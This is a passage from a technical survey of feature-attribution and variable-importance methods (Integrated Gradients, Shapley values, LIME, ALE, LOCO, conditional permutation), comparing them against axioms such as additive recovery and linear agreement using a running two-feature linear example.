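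The integral works only if the slope of $f_j$ determines how $f_j$ changes. It fails for a decision tree, whose prediction is flat except for jumps. If a feature crosses a threshold and raises the prediction by 10, Integrated Gradients still gives it zero, because the slope is zero at almost every point of the path. Bilodeau and colleagues list two sufficient conditions for completeness. The first is that the model is continuously differentiable everywhere. The second is that the model has bounded slopes, its inputs form an open set, and it is differentiable at almost every point of the line between any two inputs. Even $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the requirement on lines. It has a kink only where $x_1 = x_2$, but the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on that kink.

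A list of attributions doesn't show whether the model is additive. To test for additivity, Butler and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients twice, first to the model and then to one feature's attribution, treated as a function of all the inputs. If the model is additive, the second step gives every other feature an attribution of zero.

### Conditional removal

Under conditional removal, the features still missing from $S$ contribute their expected values given what is known:

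$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} E[f_i(X_i) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Adding feature $j$ now replaces the expected value of $f_j$ with its actual value and also updates the expected value of $f_k$ for every feature $k$ that is still missing. This update breaks additive recovery, and so does the fact that the expected value of $f_j$ depends on which features are already present.

For a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, averaging over the two orders gives

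$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\beta_1x_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\beta_2x_1,$$

and the same formula with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$. The first term is the correct contribution. The second is the part of it that $X_2$ has already predicted when $X_2$ comes first, and the third is what $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$ when $X_1$ comes first. In the running example at $(1, 1)$, $X_1$ gets $2 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7$ and $X_2$ gets $1 - 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3$.

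If $x_2$ changes to $-1$, the attribution of $X_1$ rises from 1.7 to 2.9, even though neither $x_1$ nor its coefficient has changed. The attribution can also have the wrong sign. At $(0.2, 1)$, $X_1$ is above its average and has a positive coefficient, but its attribution is $-0.14$ because 0.2 is below 0.6, the expected value of $X_1$ given $x_2 = 1$.

In the proxy variant at $(1, 1)$, the attributions are 0.7 and 0.3. The feature that the function ignores gets 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work out what happens to such a feature across a whole population. When $\beta_2 = 0$, the averages of the squared attributions are

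$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{3\rho^2}{4}\Bigr)\beta_1^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\rho^2}{4}\beta_1^2.$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$ and a correlation of 0.6, these are 0.73 and 0.09. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 0.25, so the unused feature appears as important as the only feature the model uses. Marginal removal gives 1 and 0 at any correlation.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's predictions at perturbed inputs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed the default implementation for tables of continuous features. This implementation cuts each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles. To make a perturbed input, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately and draws a value from that bin. For each feature, it records a 1 if the perturbed value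 falls in the same bin as the original value and a 0 otherwise. Perturbed inputs with more zeros get less weight. LIME then runs a weighted linear regression of the predictions on these zeros and ones, and the coefficients are the explanation.

With many perturbed inputs, the coefficients settle at values for which Garreau and von Luxburg give an explicit formula. If all perturbed inputs have nearly equal weight, the formula for four bins is

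$$\beta_j = \frac{4}{3}\Bigl(E[f(X') \mid X'_j \text{ in the bin of } x_j] - E[f(X')]\Bigr),$$

where $X'$ is a perturbed input. For an additive model, every term except $f_j$ has the same average in both expectations, because LIME draws the features independently, and so it cancels. What remains is the average of $f_j$ over the bin that contains $x_j$, minus its average over the other three bins. Their general formula reduces to the same thing for any setting of the weights. So LIME satisfies additive recovery in this limit, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero apart from sampling noise.

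LIME isn't complete, though. In the running example, the coefficients at $(1, 1)$ are about 3.7 and 1.8. Their ratio is right, but they sum to 5.5 instead of 3. The coefficient of $X_1$ would also be 3.7 at any other value in the top quartile, so LIME gives $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_1 = 3$ the same coefficient.

The choice of bins can hide a feature entirely. If $f_j(x_j) = x_j^2$, the distribution of $x_j$ is symmetric about zero, and two bins meet at zero, then $f_j$ has the same average in both bins and the coefficient is zero at every input. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, analyzed a modified LIME and found that its coefficients on a linear model were proportional to the gradient, but that badly chosen parameters could make it miss important features.

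Other versions of LIME pass similar tests on linear models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that, for a linear model applied to text, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, a measure of how typical the word is of that document. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random points near the input, and C-LIME, a LIME variant, return scores proportional to a linear function's weights. The paper treats this as a sanity check, which seems right because a linear function's weights can be read directly, without an explanation method.

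When LIME's regression uses the feature values themselves instead of bins, its coefficients are slopes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* converts them into contributions by multiplying each by $x_j$ minus its mean, which gives 2 and 1 in the running example. For nonlinear models, such a regression satisfies additive recovery only if the perturbed features are independent. Suppose the model is $x_2^2$ and $X_1$ is close to $X_2^2$ in the perturbed inputs. A linear regression on both features will then assign most of the importance to $X_1$, which the model doesn't use.

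### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Some methods draw a curve for each feature instead of explaining one input at a time, and the curve's value at $x_j$ gives an attribution. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when feature $j$ takes a given value and the other features keep their marginal distribution. After centring, its height at $x_j$ is the change from adding $j$ to the empty set under marginal removal, so the proof above covers it. For an additive model, the curve is $f_j$ up to a constant.

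A conditional plot instead averages the predictions among cases with a given $x_j$. In the running example, its slope for $X_1$ is 2.6. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that a conditional plot recovers the parts of an additive function only if all the features are independent.

One might conclude that additive recovery and conditional distributions don't mix. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are a counterexample. For a differentiable model with two features, the curve for $X_1$ is

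$$\int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} E\Bigl[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X_1, X_2) \,\Big|\, X_1 = z\Bigr]dz,$$

minus a constant that centres it. The expectation uses the conditional distribution of $X_2$, but it averages the slope instead of the prediction. In an additive model the slope is $f_1'(z)$, which doesn't involve $X_2$, so it makes no difference which distribution of $X_2$ the average uses. Integrating the slope gives $f_1$ back. Apley's 2019 revision of the paper that introduced these plots, written with Jingyu Zhu, calls this "additive recovery", three years before the paper on marginal effects used the name.

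In practice, the method cuts the range of $X_1$ into narrow intervals. For each case in an interval, it takes the difference between the predictions at the interval's two ends, keeping the case's own value of $X_2$. It then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. For $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ appears in both predictions, so it cancels. Apley compares this to a paired experiment, where measuring the same subject twice removes the effects specific to that subject. Each case moves no further than the ends of its own interval, so the inputs stay close to the data.

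| Attributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Running example, $(1, 1)$ | Running example, $(1, -1)$ | Proxy variant, $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley, Integrated Gradients from 0, partial dependence, ALE | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| LIME with four bins (approximate) | 3.7, 1.8 | 3.7, −1.8 | 1.8, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.7, 1.3 | 2.9, −1.9 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Conditional plot | 2.6, 2.2 | 2.6, −2.2 | 1, 0.6 |

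Tan and colleagues also consider fitting the curves directly, by training an additive model to match the black box's outputs. If the black box is additive, its own parts fit perfectly, so this approach also recovers them. But when features are strongly correlated, other sets of curves fit almost as well, and a small fitting error can shift much of the effect from one feature to another.

Additive recovery doesn't establish how well the curves summarize a model that is not additive. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures this by adding up the curves and checking how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. To get a curve from SHAP, it averages the attributions of cases with similar values of a feature. The sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best additive approximation to the model when the features are independent, but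 not necessarily when they are dependent. In tests on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when the features were independent, but better on the real data, where the features were dependent.

### True to the model or true to the data

Additive recovery strongly favors marginal removal, but many researchers still prefer conditional removal because they object to the inputs on which marginal removal evaluates the model. In a 2020 paper, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee described the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

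Supporters of the model side argue that an attribution should describe the function that produced the prediction. In another paper from the same year, Dominik Janzing and co-authors treat this as a causal question about the model's inputs. Setting $x_2$ by hand does not change $x_1$, even if the two are strongly correlated in the population, so replacing one should leave the other unchanged. On this view, the 0.3 that conditional removal gives to the proxy feature is an error. Zhu and Apley largely agree, and their list of desirable properties includes additive recovery and a zero score for unused features.

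Zhu and Apley name Christopher Frye and co-authors among those who have developed ways to estimate the conditional distributions, so that the model only has to make predictions for realistic inputs. These methods are meant to avoid a difficulty with additive recovery. Its proof is valid, but it assumes that the model is additive everywhere, including where there are no data, and training a flexible model does not ensure that.

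A modified version of the running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model is $2x_1 + x_2$, plus 100 whenever $x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 4. With a correlation of 0.6, that happens in about four cases in a million, so no ordinary test would detect the extra term. At $(2, 1.2)$ both versions predict 5.2, and the original has marginal Shapley values of 4 and 1.2. Removing $X_2$ means drawing its value from the whole population, and about 2% of these draws are below $-2$, which triggers the extra 100 in the modified version. Its marginal Shapley values are therefore roughly 5.14 and 0.06. The contribution of $X_2$ falls almost to zero because of how the model behaves on inputs that almost never occur. The conditional Shapley values, 3.88 and 1.32, change by less than 0.01.

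Someone on the model side could reply that the modified model is a different function and should get different attributions. That is fair if the user wants to know about the function on all possible inputs, but much less convincing if they want to know why this applicant got this prediction.

The problem also occurs in real data. Apley fitted a neural network to about 17,000 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with strongly correlated features such as month, temperature and "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. In the partial dependence plot, predicted rentals keep rising with feeling temperature even above 40 °C. The ALE plot for the same network peaks at about 26 °C and then falls. Apley prefers the ALE plot because it agrees with common sense, which is weak evidence by itself, since a network can learn an implausible relationship. A more specific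 problem is that the partial dependence plot averages over combinations like a feeling temperature of 40 °C on a freezing January day. It may describe the network's behaviour on them correctly, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know about hot days.

Conditional removal has other drawbacks besides the loss of additive recovery. It requires estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of features, which is hard with many features, and errors in these estimates carry over into the attributions. The attributions are also difficult to interpret, because a feature can get credit for being correlated with a useful one, whether or not there is a causal link. Zhu and Apley discuss the example of scurvy, which citrus fruit prevents because it contains vitamin C. In a model that uses both citrus and vitamin C intake, citrus might get a coefficient of zero. Conditional removal would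 still give it some credit, which seems more useful to someone choosing food for a ship's crew. But it would also give credit to the number of citrus crates on board, even though the crates don't prevent scurvy unless the crew eats the fruit.

Chen and co-authors concluded that the right choice depends on the application. This is reasonable when the question is clear, but a user who wants to understand a model must still choose between unrealistic inputs and misplaced credit. ALE avoids both in the cases above. In the modified example, its curves are still essentially $2x_1$ and $x_2$, because its small steps almost never reach the region with the extra 100. Zhu and Apley use the same idea to build an importance measure for whole populations. In their experiments, its rankings agreed closely with those from marginal removal when the fitted model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when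 the model extrapolated badly.

However, ALE can't fully replace SHAP. Each feature has one curve for all cases, so if the model has interactions, the heights of the curves at a given input generally don't add up to the prediction. Apley also warns against reading a curve as what would happen if $x_1$ moved across its whole range while $x_2$ stayed fixed. When the features are highly correlated, such a move goes outside the data, where the outcome is unknown.

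## Axioms for importance in a population: zero scores, freedom from correlation and linear agreement

The Shapley axioms constrain how a rule treats every subset of features. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose axioms for importance measures, which score features across a whole population. Their axioms refer only to the regression function $\mu$ and the distribution of the data.

### Three axioms about the regression function

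Write $\psi_j$ for the importance of feature $j$. The axioms are:

- Functional dependence: $\psi_j = 0$ if and only if $\mu(x)$ does not depend on $x_j$.
- Correlation-free: $\psi_j$ may depend on the distribution of $Y$ given the features, on the distribution of $X_j$ and on the joint distribution of the other features, but not on how $X_j$ is related to them.
- Linear agreement: if $\mu(x) = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, then $\psi_j = \beta_j^2$.

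In the running example, linear agreement requires scores of 4 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$ at any correlation. The Shapley value of explained variance is 4.66 for $X_1$ and 2.74 for $X_2$. It would be 4 and 1 if the features were independent, so it isn't correlation-free. It also violates functional dependence, because in the proxy variant it gives a score of 0.18 to $X_2$, which the regression function ignores.

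All three axioms are modelled on the ordinary regression coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) point out in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* that correlation between the features affects the standard error of an estimated coefficient but not the coefficient itself. With two features whose correlation is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 at $\rho = 0.6$ and about 7 at $\rho = 0.99$. Under the correlation-free axiom, correlation must also leave the true value of an importance measure unchanged when $\mu$ is not linear.

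Linear agreement is the axiom they defend least firmly. They consider the coefficient an unambiguous measure of importance in a linear model, and note that some local methods use it this way. But they acknowledge that this is debatable, and that dropping the axiom would not change their main messages. The axiom mostly serves to fix the scale of the scores, since doubling every score would still satisfy the other two axioms.

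Even with linear agreement, the axioms don't single out one measure. Suppose $\mu(x) = x_1^2$ and $X_1$ is standard normal. The variance of $\mu$ divided by the variance of $X_1$ is 2, while the average squared slope of $\mu$ is 4. Both quantities equal $\beta_1^2$ when $\mu(x) = \beta_1x_1$, and both are special cases of measures that Verdinelli and Wasserman offer as satisfying their axioms. (The slope version needs a smooth $\mu$. On a step function it is zero, just as Integrated Gradients is on a decision tree.)

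### Squared coefficients and units

A squared coefficient depends on the units of the feature. Suppose $X_1$ in the running example is a length in metres. If the analyst records it in centimetres, its values become 100 times as large, its coefficient falls from 2 to 0.02, and its score falls from 4 to 0.0004. The change of unit alone moves $X_1$ far below $X_2$ in the ranking, which is a serious defect because people mostly use importance scores to rank features.

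Multiplying the squared coefficient by the feature's variance removes the dependence on the unit. The product $\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$ is the variance of the term $\beta_jX_j$, which is 4 in either unit. Verdinelli and Wasserman used this scale in their 2021 paper, and only later divided by the variance to recover $\beta_j^2$. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, keep the squared coefficient but assume that the analyst has standardised the features first. This is equivalent because the coefficient of a standardised feature is $\beta_j$ times the feature's standard deviation.

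The variance scale also has a drawback, because its scores depend on the population. Suppose two cities have the same price formula, but flats vary widely in size in one and hardly at all in the other. Floor area gets a large score in the first city and a score near zero in the second. This is sensible for explaining why prices differ within a city, but misleading for judging what an extra square metre is worth. The correlation-free axiom allows either scale because it lets the score depend on the feature's own distribution.

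### Additive recovery for a population

For an importance measure, additive recovery lets $\psi_j$ depend only on $f_j$ and the distribution of $X_j$ whenever $\mu$ is a sum of one-feature functions. The obvious choice is

$$\psi_j = \operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j)),$$

which is the average square of the complete attribution $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$. The average absolute attribution would also do, and so would the average squared slope. The average of $f_j(X_j)^2$ would not, because it depends on how constants are divided between the functions.

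The measure in Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2021 paper has the variance form. It draws $X_j$ independently of the other features and asks how far $\mu$ then moves, on average, from its mean over $X_j$:

$$\psi_j = E\Bigl[\bigl(\mu(X_j', X_{-j}) - \mu_0(X_{-j})\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad \mu_0(x_{-j}) = E[\mu(X_j', x_{-j})].$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$, and $X_j'$ is the independent draw. In an additive model, every term except $f_j$ appears in both $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and cancels. This leaves the average of $(f_j(X_j') - E[f_j(X_j')])^2$, which is the variance of $f_j$.

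Linear functions are additive, so additive recovery implies linear agreement, meaning that a feature's score in a linear model can depend only on $\beta_j$ and the distribution of $X_j$. With the variance form, the score is $\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$. The converse fails because linear agreement doesn't restrict the scores for nonlinear functions. For example, suppose each feature's score is its squared coefficient in the best linear approximation to $\mu$. This measure satisfies linear agreement because the approximation is exact in a linear model. But take the additive function $\mu(x) = x_2^2$, where $X_2$ is standard normal and $X_1$ is $X_2^2$ plus independent noise with variance 0.5. The best linear approximation is a constant plus $0.8x_1$, so $X_1$ scores 0.64 and $X_2$ scores zero, although $\mu$ depends only on $X_2$.

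Functional dependence rules out this rule, but all three axioms still don't guarantee additive recovery. One counterexample is the 2021 measure divided by the variance of $X_j$ and multiplied by one plus the average squared distance between $\mu$ and the nearest linear function, computed as if $X_j$ were independent of the other features. The extra factor is 1 in linear models and never 0, so all three axioms hold. But replacing $f_2(x_2) = x_2$ with $x_2^2$ raises the score of $X_1$. This rule is artificial, but it means that additive recovery needs its own proof for each measure.

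### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues think that axioms about the size of scores are too restrictive, since people want different things from an importance measure. They keep only a condition on when the score is zero:

$$\psi_j = 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}.$$

The right-hand side means that $X_j$ adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this the minimal axiom. It connects importance to variable selection, the search for the smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them. Statisticians have many tests for conditional independence, some with a guaranteed limit on false positives, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no test designed for functional dependence. They assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, because otherwise the smallest set might not be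 unique.

In their opening example, essentially the proxy variant, two normal features have correlation 0.6 and the outcome depends on only one of them. With gradient boosting on 10,000 samples, the Shapley value of predictive power was clearly nonzero for the other feature, which they count as a false discovery.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether a given biomarker is still needed once the others are available. The minimal axiom fits only the second question. The two questions can have opposite answers. A proxy is associated with the outcome but not needed. If $Y$ records whether two fair coins differ, each coin is needed but not associated with $Y$, because the two coins together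 determine $Y$ while either one alone gives no information about it.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, explicitly want a feature that carries predictive signal to get a positive score even if it adds nothing to the other features, which is the opposite of the minimal axiom. They require a zero only if the regression function does not depend on the feature and the feature is independent of the others. By that standard, $X_2$ in the proxy variant should score above zero. They present the scores as a description of where the signal appears, and warn against using them to select features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that such scores inflate the importance of irrelevant features. This is a valid objection to using the scores for selection, but hardly to a measure meant for another purpose.

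### When the two zero conditions agree

The minimal axiom and functional dependence both give the proxy feature a score of zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the two always agree if the noise is additive, meaning that $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of all the features.

One direction is immediate. If $\mu$ doesn't use $X_j$, then $Y$ is a function of the other features plus noise that has nothing to do with $X_j$, so $X_j$ provides no further information. For the other direction, they rely on a proof in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), an earlier paper of theirs, which computes the average of $Y^2$ given $X_{-j}$ in two ways. Expanding the square gives

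$$E[Y^2 \mid X_{-j}] = E[\mu(X)^2 \mid X_{-j}] + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Writing $Y^2$ as $Y(\mu(X) + \varepsilon)$ and using the conditional independence of $Y$ and $X_j$ gives

$$E[Y^2 \mid X_{-j}] = \bigl(E[\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}]\bigr)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

So given $X_{-j}$, the average of $\mu(X)^2$ equals the square of the average of $\mu(X)$. This means $\mu(X)$ has no variance left and is a function of $X_{-j}$ alone. A shorter argument needs no assumption about the noise. If $X_j$ doesn't change the distribution of $Y$ given the other features, it doesn't change the mean of that distribution either.

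The first direction needs the assumption, as a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows. In the version that Reyero Lobo and colleagues use, $Y$ is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$, and the two features are independent. (The original draws $X_2$ from a standard normal distribution, which would make the variance negative half the time, but the example works with any positive $X_2$.) The regression function is $x_1$, so functional dependence gives $X_2$ a score of zero. Yet $X_2$ determines how widely $Y$ spreads around $X_1$, so the minimal axiom requires a nonzero score. For instance, self-employed and salaried people might earn the same on average, while the incomes of the self-employed vary much more.

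Measures based on squared error can't detect such a feature. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, which doesn't use $X_2$, so replacing the values of $X_2$ changes no predictions. Du and colleagues prove the corresponding result for LOCO, which drops the feature and refits the model. The LOCO score is zero exactly when the feature leaves the conditional mean unchanged.

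The problem doesn't arise for binary outcomes, because the probability of a 1 determines the whole distribution. For continuous outcomes, Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede that their framework leaves out effects on the variance alone, and argue that a predictive model can't capture them anyway. That is true of models that predict only an average, but a model that predicts the full distribution of incomes would do worse without knowing who is self-employed.

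### Why linear agreement conflicts with completeness

Under linear agreement, the scores in the running example add up to $4 + 1 = 5$. The explained variance is 7.4. A measure that satisfies linear agreement therefore can't also divide the explained variance completely. For any linear model,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X)) = \sum_j \beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j) + 2\sum_{i<j}\beta_i\beta_j\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j),$$

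and the squared coefficients account only for the first sum, even on the variance scale. The rest, here 2.4, arises because $X_1$ and $X_2$ tend to be high or low together. With a negative correlation the scores add up to too much.

| Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Sum of squared coefficients | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 7.4 |

Changing the formula for the individual scores would not remove the contradiction. Under additive recovery, each score depends only on the feature's own function and distribution. These are the same in every row, so the sum of the scores must be too. With two features, the correlation-free axiom alone leads to the same contradiction. The axioms conflict with completeness for explained variance, whatever scores one assigns to linear models.

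These properties can't all hold together, and Du and colleagues keep completeness. They start from a 1993 decomposition by Genizi that splits the explained variance of a linear model among correlated features. In the running example, this decomposition gives 4.66 and 2.74, the same as the Shapley value, so the score of $X_1$ includes part of the 2.4.

Attributions of single predictions escape the conflict because their total is different. The distance of a prediction from the average is a plain sum, $2x_1 + x_2$ in the running example, and correlation affects only how often particular values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur together. At $(1, 1)$ the attributions 2 and 1 add up to 3 at any correlation. The covariance enters only when one squares the predictions and averages over the population:

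$$E[(2X_1 + X_2)^2] = 4 + 1 + 4E[X_1X_2] = 5 + 4\rho.$$

Squaring each attribution and then averaging gives scores of 4 and 1, which satisfy linear agreement but leave out the product term. Multiplying each attribution by the sum of the attributions before averaging splits that term equally. At a correlation of 0.6, this gives scores of 5.2 and 2.2, which add up to 7.4. But each feature's score then depends on the other's coefficient, and at a correlation of −0.6 the score of $X_2$ is −0.2.

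### Should correlation affect importance?

Under the correlation-free axiom, any influence of correlation on the score is a distortion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute this, using house prices as an example. Surface area and number of rooms are correlated and provide overlapping information, while the neighbourhood may add information that neither provides. Whether the overlap should lower the scores of area and rooms depends on what the scores are for. It should if the aim is to measure what each feature contributes uniquely, but lower scores may be undesirable if the aim is to find useful predictors, since both features remain useful.

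Verdinelli and Wasserman could agree with much of this and still reply that a discount changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose two cities have the same price formula, but area and rooms are more strongly correlated in one of them. A measure of unique contribution gives area different scores in the two cities, and a reader could easily conclude that area affects prices differently. In the running example, dropping $X_1$ loses 4 units of accuracy at a correlation of 0 and 2.56 at 0.6, though its coefficient is 2 in both cases. Verdinelli and Wasserman would rather keep the target fixed and let correlation make the estimate more uncertain. When features are perfectly correlated, they would rather report that the data can't determine a feature's importance than report that it is small.

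This answer is useful to someone who wants to understand the price formula, but less relevant to a surveyor who already has the area on file and is deciding whether counting rooms is worth the effort.

Like marginal removal, the axiom also has the practical drawback of making the score depend on inputs far from the data. A correlation-free score must be the same at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0, so the value of $\mu$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$ must affect the score even when that $x_2$ is 28 standard deviations from the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1 = 2$. Partly for this reason, Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a rescaled version of LOCO for general use, even though it is free from correlation only in linear models.

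## Leaving a feature out: LOCO, conditional permutation and corrections for correlation

LOCO is the loss of accuracy that results from dropping a feature and refitting the model. Write $\mu_{-j}$ for the best prediction from all features except $j$. With squared error, the LOCO score is

$$\psi_j = E\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

The noise appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves the average squared distance between $\mu(X)$ and $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$. Since $\mu_{-j}$ is the average of $\mu$ given the other features, this distance is a variance:

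$$\psi_j = E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\bigr].$$

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how a computer model's output responds to its inputs, call this quantity the total Sobol' index. Dividing it by the variance of $Y$ gives the drop in $R^2$ (the share of variance explained).

In a linear model, $\beta_jX_j$ is the only term that still varies once the other features are fixed. Let $\nu_j(X_{-j})$ be the best prediction of $X_j$ from the other features. Then

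$$\psi_j = \beta_j^2\,E\bigl[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\bigr],$$

the squared coefficient times the variance of the part of $X_j$ that the other features can't predict. In the running example, the best prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.6x_2$, which leaves a variance of $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. So $X_1$ scores $4 \times 0.64 = 2.56$ and $X_2$ scores $1 \times 0.64 = 0.64$. In the proxy variant the scores are 0.64 and 0.

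These numbers are easy to interpret. Without $X_1$, the expected squared error rises by 2.56. Du and colleagues consider this increase the right target for deciding which features to select, pay for or discard, because information that another feature already provides is redundant for those decisions.

The scores are harder to use for understanding the regression function. At a correlation of 0.99, the two features in the running example score 0.08 and 0.02, yet together they explain 8.96 units of variance. As a remedy, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest computing LOCO for a growing group of features. The analyst starts with one feature, repeatedly adds the feature most correlated with the group, and plots the score. A jump from 0.08 to 8.96 shows that the small score was due to redundancy.

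### Three ways to estimate the same index

Refitting requires one model with all the features and another for each feature left out. Conditional removal instead averages the full model's predictions over draws of $X_j$. It matches refitting when the full model is the true regression function.

Conditional permutation is cheaper still, because it uses a single draw for each case. It replaces $X_j$ with a value $\tilde X_j$ drawn given the other features and measures how much the model's error rises. Given $X_{-j}$, the old and new predictions are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so

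$$E\bigl[(Y - \mu(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr] = 2\psi_j.$$

In the running example, the error rises by 5.12 for $X_1$ and 1.28 for $X_2$. Averaging the predictions over $m$ draws before computing the error changes the factor from 2 to $1 + 1/m$, which is 1.02 with 50 draws. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* derives this factor and corrects an earlier theorem by Hooker and co-authors that dropping a feature and conditionally permuting it give the same number.

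Reyero Lobo and colleagues use these equivalences to argue that the usual division of methods into refitting, averaging and perturbing is misleading. They are responding to Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which says that LOCO and conditional permutation measure different things because refitting also shows how the learning algorithm behaves when a feature is missing. The first quantity in their list of equivalences, the average variance of $Y$ given the other features, is too large by the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 1, it would be 3.56 for $X_1$ instead of 2.56.

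Both positions have merit. The equivalences hold for the true regression function, but a fitted model can be wrong. Suppose the fitting procedure returns $2.6x_1$ for the running example, as before, and $2.2x_2$ when $X_1$ is missing. Refitting then gives $X_1$ a score of 1.92, while half the conditional permutation score is 3.33. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can treat this gap as estimation error. For an auditor examining this particular model, the two numbers measure different things.

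Conditional permutation also needs a way to draw from the conditional distribution. Zhu and Apley trace the method to a 2008 paper on random forests by Strobl and co-authors, who shuffled a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. With many features, few cases are similar in all of them, so the groups have to include less similar cases and the shuffled values can again be unrealistic.

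A newer version, which Chamma, Engemann and Thirion studied in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), predicts $X_j$ from the other features and shuffles only the prediction errors. For a case with $x_2 = 1$, it would add another case's error to the predicted value of 0.6. This is valid if the errors are independent of the other features, as they are for jointly normal features. It fails if, say, incomes vary more among older people, because a young person could then receive an error typical of an old one.

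LOCO and conditional permutation also differ in how reliably they give irrelevant features a score of zero. LOCO subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, which generally don't cancel. Conditional permutation uses the same model twice. If that model ignores the feature, replacing its values changes nothing, however bad the replacements are. If the replacements are good, an irrelevant feature gets a score near zero even when the model uses it. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* calls this double robustness. In a linear model with normal features, ten times as much training data cuts LOCO's bias for an irrelevant feature to about a tenth, and conditional permutation's bias to about a hundredth.

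### Which axioms LOCO meets

LOCO is zero exactly when leaving the feature out doesn't change the best prediction. So if no feature is redundant, LOCO satisfies the functional dependence axiom, and if the noise is also additive, it satisfies the minimal axiom too.

Features can be redundant even if none is an exact function of the others, though this is the usual assumption for ruling out redundancy. Suppose two sensors read about 0 when a machine is off and about 10 when it is on, each with its own small error, and the outcome depends only on whether the machine is on. Neither reading is an exact function of the other, but either one is enough to tell whether the machine is on. LOCO is therefore zero for both sensors, which is consistent with the minimal axiom. Whether they should get zero under functional dependence is unclear, because one can write the regression function with either sensor.

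LOCO fails linear agreement, because the scores in the running example are 2.56 and 0.64 instead of 4 and 1. Its failure of additive recovery is only partial. In an additive model, fixing the other features fixes their terms too, so

$$\psi_j = E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f_j(X_j) \mid X_{-j})\bigr].$$

In the running example, replacing $x_2$ with $5x_2$ or $x_2^2$ does not change the score of $X_1$. The score does change with the correlation, so it also violates the correlation-free axiom.

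In an additive model, correlation can lower a feature's score but not raise it, because knowing the other features can't increase the average remaining variance of that feature's own term. With interactions, correlation can also raise the score. For $\mu(x) = x_1^2x_2^2$ with standard normal features, each feature's score is 6 when the features are independent and 16.3 when their correlation is 0.6.

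### Normalised and decorrelated LOCO

The formula for linear models suggests a simple correction. Verdinelli and Wasserman divide LOCO by the variance of the part of $X_j$ that the other features can't predict:

$$\psi_j^{\text{norm}} = \frac{E\bigl[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr]}{E\bigl[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\bigr]}.$$

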